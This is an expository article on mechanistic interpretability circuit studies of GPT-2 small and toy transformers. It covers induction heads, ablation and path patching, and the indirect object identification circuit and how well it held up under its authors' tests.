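# What the small-circuit studies of 2022 to 2024 found in GPT-2 small and toy transformers, and how well it generalized

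## What a circuit is and how researchers looked for one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code. Researchers usually explain a single behaviour by describing a circuit, which is a small set of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that produces the behaviour more or less by itself.

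From 2022 to 2024, researchers described circuits for a handful of narrow tasks, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence and adding numbers modulo a prime. Most of them studied GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, or toy transformers they trained themselves on one artificial task. How well these explanations generalize to other prompts and models depends a good deal on how the researchers found them.

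### The parts of a transformer

A GPT-type model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model is a decoder-only transformer, so the computation at one token can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

At each token position the model holds a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of one vector representing the token and another representing its position. Each layer then adds to it, first with a set of attention heads and then with a feed-forward block, the MLP. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The stream only carries information between components, so a component in layer 9 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote. After the last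 layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component added to the logit of "Mary", though the rescaling complicates this slightly.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with one MLP and 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and then its number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

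Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separate calculations. One of them settles where the head reads from:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information and $x_j$ the stream at a position that might supply it. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a "query", $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a "key", and a good match between the two gives position $j$ a large share of the attention. (Real models also divide the match by a constant.) The product of the two matrices is the QK matrix. The other calculation settles what the head copies across:

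$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

$W_V$ determines what the head reads from each source position, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result to the stream at position $i$. Their product is the OV matrix. Each head in GPT-2 small handles only 64 dimensions, so many heads can share the stream without interfering with each other.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It can combine the information already there in nonlinear ways, which a head's OV matrix cannot do, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. MLPs have also been much harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models and called this a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

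### Induction heads

An attention head can use the output of an earlier head to compute its query, its key or its value (the information it copies). The best-known case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs.

Take the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an example from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. GPT-2 splits the name into "N" and "athan". After a lone "N" the model has many plausible continuations, but after this prompt it strongly favours "athan". The simplest mechanism needs two heads:

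1. At the position of "athan", a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends one step back and adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was "N".
2. At the second "N", the *induction head* in a later layer sends out a query for "N". The keys it compares this with carry information about preceding tokens, so the best match is the position of "athan".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "athan" to the current position and raises its logit.

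A model with a single attention layer cannot do this because it has no earlier head to label the positions. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, text unlike anything in training, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used that test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Random sequences rule out heads that rely only on which words tend to go together. Across the 34 transformers they studied, models with more than one layer acquired induction heads abruptly and early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and their ability to use earlier context jumped at the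 same time. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of that ability in models of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones.

The definition of an induction head describes what the head does on repeated random sequences, but doesn't specify what it does on other text. Researchers later found induction heads in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their role in that circuit differs from the one they are named for.

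### What counts as a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and most later work adopted their definition. They represented the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the interactions between those components. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Earlier work on image models used "features", meaningful directions in the network's activations, as the nodes, and Wang and colleagues note that their definition is coarser.

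Writers differ on whether a circuit has to be minimal. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, define it as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically test only whether the parts they found are sufficient, without claiming that no smaller set would be.

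To show that a circuit performs a task by itself, researchers have to switch off everything else in the model. They can do this in several ways, and the result can depend on which one they use.

### Ablation and patching on three components

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. A reads the prompt and writes a number. B doubles that number. C adds the numbers it receives from A and B, subtracts 3, and outputs the result as the logit difference. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. On a clean prompt, A writes 3, B writes 6 and the logit difference is 6. On a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but lacks the information needed for the task, A writes 1, B writes 2 and the logit difference is 0.

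| Intervention | A's value as B receives it | A's value as C receives it | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean prompt | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| None, corrupted prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of A | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean ablation of A (average 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Resample ablation of A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path patching, A to C only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Path patching, A to B only | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero. In the toy network this lowers the score to −3, which would normally mean that the model favors the wrong answer, whereas a prompt with no useful information gives 0. The score falls too far because C's subtraction of 3 is designed for an A that always writes at least 1. Wang and colleagues suspected the same problem in GPT-2 small, where later components may rely on the average output of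 earlier ones. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. If half of those prompts are clean and half corrupted, A's average is 2 and the score falls only to 3, because some of the task information remains in the average. If all of them are corrupted, the average is 1 and the score falls to 0. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the natural answer.

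*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt, here the corrupted one. Its defenders argue that replacing the output with zero or an average can put a network into states that no real input produces.

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, a more general technique in which researchers save activations from a run on one prompt and insert them into a run on another. The method has hardly changed since. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes it with two prompts and three forward passes. The model runs once on "The Eiffel Tower is in", once on "The Colosseum is in", and once more on the Colosseum prompt with a single activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

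Patching picks up only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that matter equally for both. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language but could miss the components that recall the city.

The direction of patching matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda call it *noising* when corrupted activations go into a clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary, and *denoising* when clean activations go into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient. The two can find different components. Suppose we remove the toy network's connection from A to B, so that both read the prompt directly, and C gives the right answer only if A *and* B are both correct. Noising any of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C,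 because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. If C instead needs only A *or* B to be correct, denoising finds all three, but noising misses A and B because either one is enough for C to give the right answer. Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed heads in the IOI study, others that had been nearly inactive took over their function.

In the original toy network, ordinary patching of A changes everything downstream of it. Noising A lowers the score by 6 points, but this doesn't show whether A acts on C directly or through B. *Path patching* tests each route separately. When C receives the corrupted value of A while B still receives the clean one, the score drops by 2. When only B receives the corrupted value, the score drops by 4.

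Wang and colleagues introduced the method and needed four passes through the model to carry it out:

1. Record all activations on the original sentence.
2. Record all activations on the corrupted sentence.
3. Rerun the original with every head frozen at its recorded output except the sending head, which gets its corrupted output. The MLPs recompute as normal. Note what input the chosen receiver would now get.
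4. Rerun the original once more, give the receiver that input, let everything after it run freely, and measure the logit difference.

A "direct" route in this sense can pass through MLPs but not through another head. *The Same But Different* (October 2024), a comparison of language models across languages, described path patching as the field's most standard technique and gave its wide adoption as the main reason to use it.

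Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea from single routes to whole hypotheses. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, all other paths receive a different input, and the score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}\right) \times 100\%$$

In the toy network, the claim that only the route through B matters leaves 2 of 6 points unexplained and scores 67%.

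They then applied the test to induction, in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The simple mechanism, in which one previous-token head supplies the keys and the induction heads otherwise read tokens directly, explained 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Letting the induction heads also read each token through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The keys were the hardest part to explain, apparently because they also used tokens further back than the preceding one. The measure is strict, since it counts the change in loss at every token and does not let errors in opposite directions cancel. Still, the standard description of the best-understood mechanism in the field left out most of what the heads were doing on ordinary text, even in a model with only 16 heads.

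### The common procedure

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed the early circuit studies in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that they had followed much the same process.

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a number that measures it. For IOI, the number is the logit difference between the two names. For the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it is the total probability of valid end years minus the total probability of invalid ones. The behaviour should be clearly defined. Conmy and colleagues considered it intractable to explain everything a language model does on its training text, so the studies focus on single tasks.

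Researchers next choose the units of the graph. They can treat whole heads and MLPs as nodes, split each head into query, key and value, separate the token positions, or go down to individual neurons. The graph that Conmy and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so the choice affects how much computation the search takes and what kind of circuit it can find.

Researchers usually search backwards from the output. They patch the path from each component to the logits, keep the few components whose paths change the measurement most, and then look for the components that feed those. For example, in the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues found that four late MLPs had most of the direct effect on the logits. An MLP has no access to earlier positions, so an attention head had to bring the start year forward, and the researchers patched again to find that head.

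The resulting diagram shows which parts matter but not what they do. To work out what each head does, researchers inspect where it attends, multiply its output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and test it on random text. Many also run the circuit alone as a check. Wang and colleagues added formal tests of whether the circuit matches the model's behavior, includes all the relevant parts, and has no unnecessary ones.

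Conmy and colleagues also say that researchers repeat the cycle with slightly different prompts or units until they are satisfied with the explanation. When to stop is largely a matter of judgement, so two careful teams could stop at different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Why GPT-2 small, and in what order

Researchers chose GPT-2 small partly for its size. Path patching takes several passes through the model for every pair of components, and Hanna and colleagues called GPT-2 small ideal for such computationally demanding, low-level work. Its weights are also public, so anyone can inspect and alter the model. Its size was also a drawback, because it was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, as Wang and colleagues noted.

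Tools then reinforced the habit. Wang and colleagues released their code in a library called Easy-Transformer, which later became TransformerLens. Neel Nanda had created it for experiments on GPT-2-style models. It lets a researcher save or overwrite any activation, and its *Getting Started* page uses an analysis of IOI as the example of exploratory research. The library is still in use in 2026, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it. Hanna and colleagues, however, ran the greater-than experiments in a different library, rust-circuit.

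Their study came out of REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23 that aimed to get many people explaining behaviours of GPT-2 small and toy models in parallel. It was run by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI paper. In the call for applicants, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that Redwood had picked its behaviours because they looked easy to interpret. They also reported that Redwood's first attempt at a more ordinary behaviour, how the model chooses between "is" and "was", had found a huge number of small effects and no tidy algorithm. This selection effect matters for any claim about generality, because the published circuits come from behaviours that seemed likely to have one.

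*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, listed further targets for newcomers. Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models at the time and wanted at least twenty. One part of the list covers circuits "in the wild", meaning in models that nobody built to be interpreted, and another covers small models trained on algorithmic problems.

The research had two strands, one on toy models and one on single tasks in a pretrained language model. The toy-model work began slightly earlier. On 15 August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which reverse-engineered the algorithm that a small transformer trained only on modular addition had learned. The full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, followed in January 2023. In October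 2022, *Emergent World Representations* examined a GPT-style model trained only on the move records of Othello games. The IOI paper started the second strand in November 2022, and the greater-than study continued it in May 2023.

Studies of toy models and of GPT-2 small provide different kinds of evidence. A toy model trained on one task does little else, so researchers can hope to explain its behaviour on every input. Nanda later wrote that interpretation in the grokking post had been unusually easy because the model was small and the task was clean and algorithmic. A circuit in GPT-2 small describes the model's behaviour on one family of prompts, and the same heads also contribute to the rest of what the model has learned.

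## How GPT-2 small picks the indirect object

Every prompt in the study by Wang and colleagues introduces two people in an opening clause, then repeats one of their names in a main clause that stops just before the other name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", even though "John" appears more often and more recently.

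Wang and colleagues traced this choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. When they ablated the other heads, the model kept 87% of its average preference for the right name.

### The sentences and the baseline

The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The others mostly vary the opening or the lead-up to the gift, and in two of them B says something to A instead of giving a gift. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template have matching token positions.

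Each template comes in two orders. The indirect object comes first in the ABBA order, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The subject comes first in the BABA order, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model that always picked the first name, or always picked the second, would fail on one of the two orders.

Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that repeats the main steps of the analysis on eight simple sentences, notes that a logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 across those eight sentences.

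GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because it also assigns some probability to words that aren't names. For the notebook's sentence about a bottle of milk, "Mary" gets 70.07% and "John" 4.54%, while "the", "them" and "his" together get more than 11%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains how GPT-2 small picks between them, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

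For comparison, Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts, sentences with three unrelated names such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These prompts provided both the corrupted activations for path patching and the averages for mean ablation. They averaged within each template because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another.

An early version of the work used averages over ordinary IOI sentences instead. Those sentences all contain a repeated name, so the averages still contained information about the repetition, and ablating the heads that detect it seemed to have little effect.

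### The sentence from input to output

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method as a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The model predicts the next word at the final "to", where counting names is awkward. As TransformerLens points out, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two "John" tokens collects the same information as a head that gives 0.6 to a single one. Detecting the repetition is much easier at the second "John", because a head only has to check whether the current token has appeared before. A model could therefore do this check there and pass the result on to the final "to".

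The notebook confirms this with activation patching. It runs the model on a sentence in which the other name repeats, then inserts the residual stream from the original sentence at one position and one layer at a time. Patching at the repeated name restores the right answer almost completely in the early layers, and patching at the final token does so after layers 7 and 8. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found the same two positions with a different method in GPT-2 small and five other language models.

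The table shows where each class of heads works in the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it came before |
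| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signal the same by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

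In layers 0 to 6, heads at the second "John" detect the repetition by attending to the first "John" or to the word after it. In layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) move this information to the final "to". There it shapes the queries of the name movers in layers 9 and 10, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

The circuit matches step 1 of the three-step algorithm only loosely, because no class of heads compiles a list of names and the earliest heads detect repetition. Step 2 corresponds more closely to the S-inhibition heads, and step 3 to the name movers.

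### Heads that write the answer

The researchers found these heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits. They patched each head's direct path to the output, one head at a time, with activations from an ABC prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

On average, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 give 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. The more one of them attends to a name, the more it writes in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This suggests the heads copy whatever name they attend to.

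To test whether the three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. They took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. They called the share of successes the copy score. All three heads scored above 95% over 1,000 samples, while an average head scored below 20%. Because the test leaves out attention, it is good evidence that these heads copy names in general, not only in the sentences where they were found.

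A simpler method in TransformerLens gives similar results. It computes logits directly from the residual stream after each layer, skipping the later layers. Measured this way, the model shows no ability to do the task before layer 7, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the attention heads in layer 9, mostly heads 9.6 and 9.9.

Name mover heads are named for what they do on IOI sentences, but their wider function may be to copy whichever tokens in the context the earlier layers direct their attention to. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, most of the name movers and backup name movers also raised the score of the correct next token, even though hardly any of the tokens were names.

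### Heads that steer the name movers

A head that copies any name it attends to would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary", so the next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary". TransformerLens describes two ways a model could exclude the repeated name. An MLP could delete "John" from the residual stream after a head had copied both names into it. Alternatively, earlier heads could stop the copying heads from attending to "John", which is what happens in GPT-2 small.

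Earlier heads can influence a name mover through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the OV matrix evidently just copies names. They also thought the keys probably mattered little, because "Mary" comes before the second "John" and its key therefore cannot contain information about the repetition. That left the queries, which the name movers compute at the final "to".

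The researchers patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, and four heads had the largest effects: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject.

From the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Wang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of information the heads could be copying from there. The token signal is the name itself, which would make the name movers avoid any token that matches "John". The position signal is the place where "John" first occurred, which would make the name movers avoid that position whatever name is in it.

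### A pointer to the name

In an ordinary IOI sentence the two signals always agree, because the name to avoid is also in the position to avoid. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on another sentence, then let the later layers run as usual. By choosing the names in the other sentence and their order, they could keep or reverse each signal independently.

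Suppose the model is reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the S-inhibition output comes from the same sentence with Anna and Tom in place of Mary and John, it still points to the second name, but it carries "Tom", which isn't in the original sentence. If it comes from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it still carries "John" but points to the first name, which is "Mary" in the original sentence. The table gives the results for all six combinations, averaged over many sentences of each kind. A positive number means the model still prefers the original indirect object.

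| Names in the sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Value from the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; John gives | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Tom; Tom gives | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary; Mary gives | original | reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary; John gives | reversed | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
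| Tom and Anna; Tom gives | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John; Mary gives | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the score by 4.4 to 4.9 points. Reversing the token signal lowers it by only about 2. When the two conflict, position wins. With the original position signal and the reversed token signal the model still chooses "Mary", and with the original token signal and the reversed position signal it chooses "John". Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

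$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The two signals also account for all of the name movers' average preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John".

So the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a pointer, a value that gives the location of some information without containing the information itself. The name movers use it to decide where to attend, and they copy the name from the sentence.

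Two later studies isolated this pointer more precisely. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the OV matrix of each S-inhibition head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. In each head, one or two components matched the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 far better than the rest. The researchers then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its main direction, scaled up or down. Scaling it one way made head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made the head attend less to the second. Nothing in the inserted vector came from the sentence, so it could not have contained either name.

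Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used optimization to search the whole residual stream at the final token, just after layer 8, for the direction that best carried the order of the names. When they patched this direction between pairs of sentences that differed only in that order, the model preferred the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Patching a direction they calculated from the name movers' attention scores, without optimizing for the model's answer, had the same effect in 45.1% of cases.

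Makelov and colleagues also showed how such a search can mislead. Inside the MLP of layer 8, it found a direction that removed 46.7% of the logit difference when patched, though replacing the MLP's entire activation did not lower the logit difference at all. They concluded that the patch had switched on a pathway the model does not normally use. A direction's ability to change the answer is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model uses it. The case for the pointer is stronger because Wang and colleagues altered complete head outputs, Merullo and colleagues started from the weights, and both found the same signal.

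### Where the pointer comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but output the location of the first, so some earlier head must already have written that location at the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for it by patching the paths from earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads' values at that token, and found four heads with a clear effect.

Two of the heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The researchers called them duplicate token heads. To see whether the heads do this outside IOI sentences, they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence.

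The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Both also passed the two tests that define an induction head. On the repeated random tokens, they were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the twenty that most raised the score of the correct next token. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, so the researchers looked for these by patching the induction heads' keys at "went". They found 2.2 and 4.11, the two heads in the model that attend most strongly to the preceding token on random text.

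Wang and colleagues then tested whether the S-inhibition heads get their signal from the duplicate token and induction heads. They replaced the output of those two types of head with output from sentences in which the position signal was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output in the same way. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore contribute almost entirely position information. The weaker token signal must reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, and the study does not establish how.

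The evidence is weaker for three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which the researchers put in the same two classes. They act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. Head 5.8 gives less than 0.1 of its attention to "went", though only the first token of the sentence gets more. Head 0.10 did not respond to duplicates in the random sequence. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, and attends to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name. The researchers suggested that all three heads amplify the position signal, but they did not test this separately.

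### Induction heads in an unexpected role

By the standard mechanism, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the score of "went". That prediction is useless in the IOI sentence, because "gave" follows the second "John". The S-inhibition heads still use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". The name movers then use that location to produce "Mary", a token the induction heads neither attended to nor would normally promote.

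The usual definition of an induction head gives no reason to expect heads 5.5 and 6.9 in this circuit. Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main function does not always fully describe what it does. They said they had not investigated how an induction head's output comes to serve as a pointer.

The researchers guessed that the pointer mostly contained the distance between the two occurrences of "John". In any one template, that distance is two tokens longer when John comes first, so it would distinguish the two orders. As a partial check, they used the S-inhibition output from sentences with a longer opening, which moved all the names later without changing the distance between them. The logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. This ruled out absolute position but could not confirm that distance mattered.

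Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, ideally ones that people can interpret. At the second "John", three directions in the output of layer 5's attention mattered for the task. All three seemed to indicate whether the repeated name had earlier appeared just before or just after "and".

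They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with output from altered sentences. In one set, they changed both names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the subject, but kept the subject on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline with the same outputs set to zero. In the other set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The distance between the names changed only in the first set, so distance cannot be the main content of the signal.

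This helps explain why induction heads can distinguish the two name orders. The token after "John" is "and" when John is the first of the two names, and "went" or another verb when John is the second. An induction head attends to that token, so even a plain copy of it would tell the orders apart. However, the experiment covered the attention layers as a whole and did not show what heads 5.5 and 6.9 each contribute.

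Kissane and colleagues also found a likely reason the circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1, the other induction head in layer 5. Head 5.1 responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row repeat. Its induction score, the average attention it gives to the token that should come next, is below 0.3 when only one token repeats and rises above 0.7 for longer repeats. Head 5.5 already scores about 0.7 when one token repeats. It is much better suited to IOI sentences, which usually repeat only the name, not the word before it.

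### What the explanation leaves out

Wang and colleagues say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", which the circuit depends on. Patching these heads' queries turned up no earlier head with a significant direct effect. Patching their keys turned up the three fuzzy heads, and also showed that heads 0.1 and 3.0, which help the task through the values, hurt it through the keys. These results do not explain why the heads attend where they do. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, later traced which earlier heads drive each head's attention on the same 15 templates, without using comparison prompts, but they too analyzed only attention heads.

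The account of the duplicate token heads is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check from the weights whether these heads' QK matrices match identical tokens or their OV matrices copy position information. Their evidence for what the heads do comes from attention patterns and patching.

The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs. The researchers concentrated on attention heads, since the task depends on moving information between tokens, and they left every MLP running normally when they tested the circuit. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers the wrong name. Ablating any single later MLP does little harm, but ablating all the later ones together reduces the logit difference to −1.1.

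The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, even though no single one of them appears to be. The experiment does not show whether they back one another up or each make a small contribution that matters only in total. In an analysis with TransformerLens, MLPs added almost nothing directly to the difference between the two names' logits, so they probably prepare the information that the heads read. The 26 heads depend on the twelve MLPs to select the right name, but the circuit does not describe what those MLPs do.

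## How the indirect object circuit did on its authors' tests

Patching had shown that each of the 26 heads matters somewhere in the IOI task, but not that the list was complete or that these heads could do the task without the model's other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the finished circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The MLPs ran normally throughout, so the tests only evaluate the choice of attention heads.

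### Three criteria

All three criteria rely on the same measurement. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, which the researchers run by mean-ablating every head outside it. The circuit's score is its average logit difference over IOI sentences:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[f(C(X); X)\right]$$

Here $X$ is a sentence, $C(X)$ is the set of logits the circuit produces for it, and $f$ is the logit difference. *Faithfulness* compares the circuit's score, $F(C)$, with the full model's, $F(M)$. The smaller the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the more faithful the circuit.

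Wang and colleagues use an imagined model to show why a faithful circuit can still be a poor explanation. The model runs two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and combines their results with an OR, so it answers correctly if either of them does. $C_1$ alone matches the model's score perfectly. But anyone who took $C_1$ for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the model to fail without it, because $C_2$ would still produce the correct answers.

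*Completeness* is meant to catch this. The circuit and the model should stay alike when the same heads are removed from both, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, let $K$ be all of $C_1$. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it scores zero, but the model can still do the task without $K$. The gap between their scores is therefore large, and $C_1$ is incomplete.

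A circuit that included every head in the model would be faithful and complete, and would explain very little. *Minimality* therefore requires each head $v$ in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this change is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundancy. If the circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one part of $C_1$ changes nothing unless $C_2$ has also been removed, in which case that part is essential.

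### The results

The circuit's score fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, which is where the 87% figure comes from. (Other ways of ablating the remaining heads give other percentages.)

Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed ten random sets of heads, then each class of heads in turn, and in both cases the circuit and the model stayed close. The third method was a greedy search that started with nothing removed. At each step, it drew ten heads at random from the circuit and removed the one that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model.

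This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found were small and combined heads from different classes, so the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing. One set consisted of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. A search for the worst case is a severe test, but the definition of completeness covers every subset, so the circuit is incomplete by its authors' own standard.

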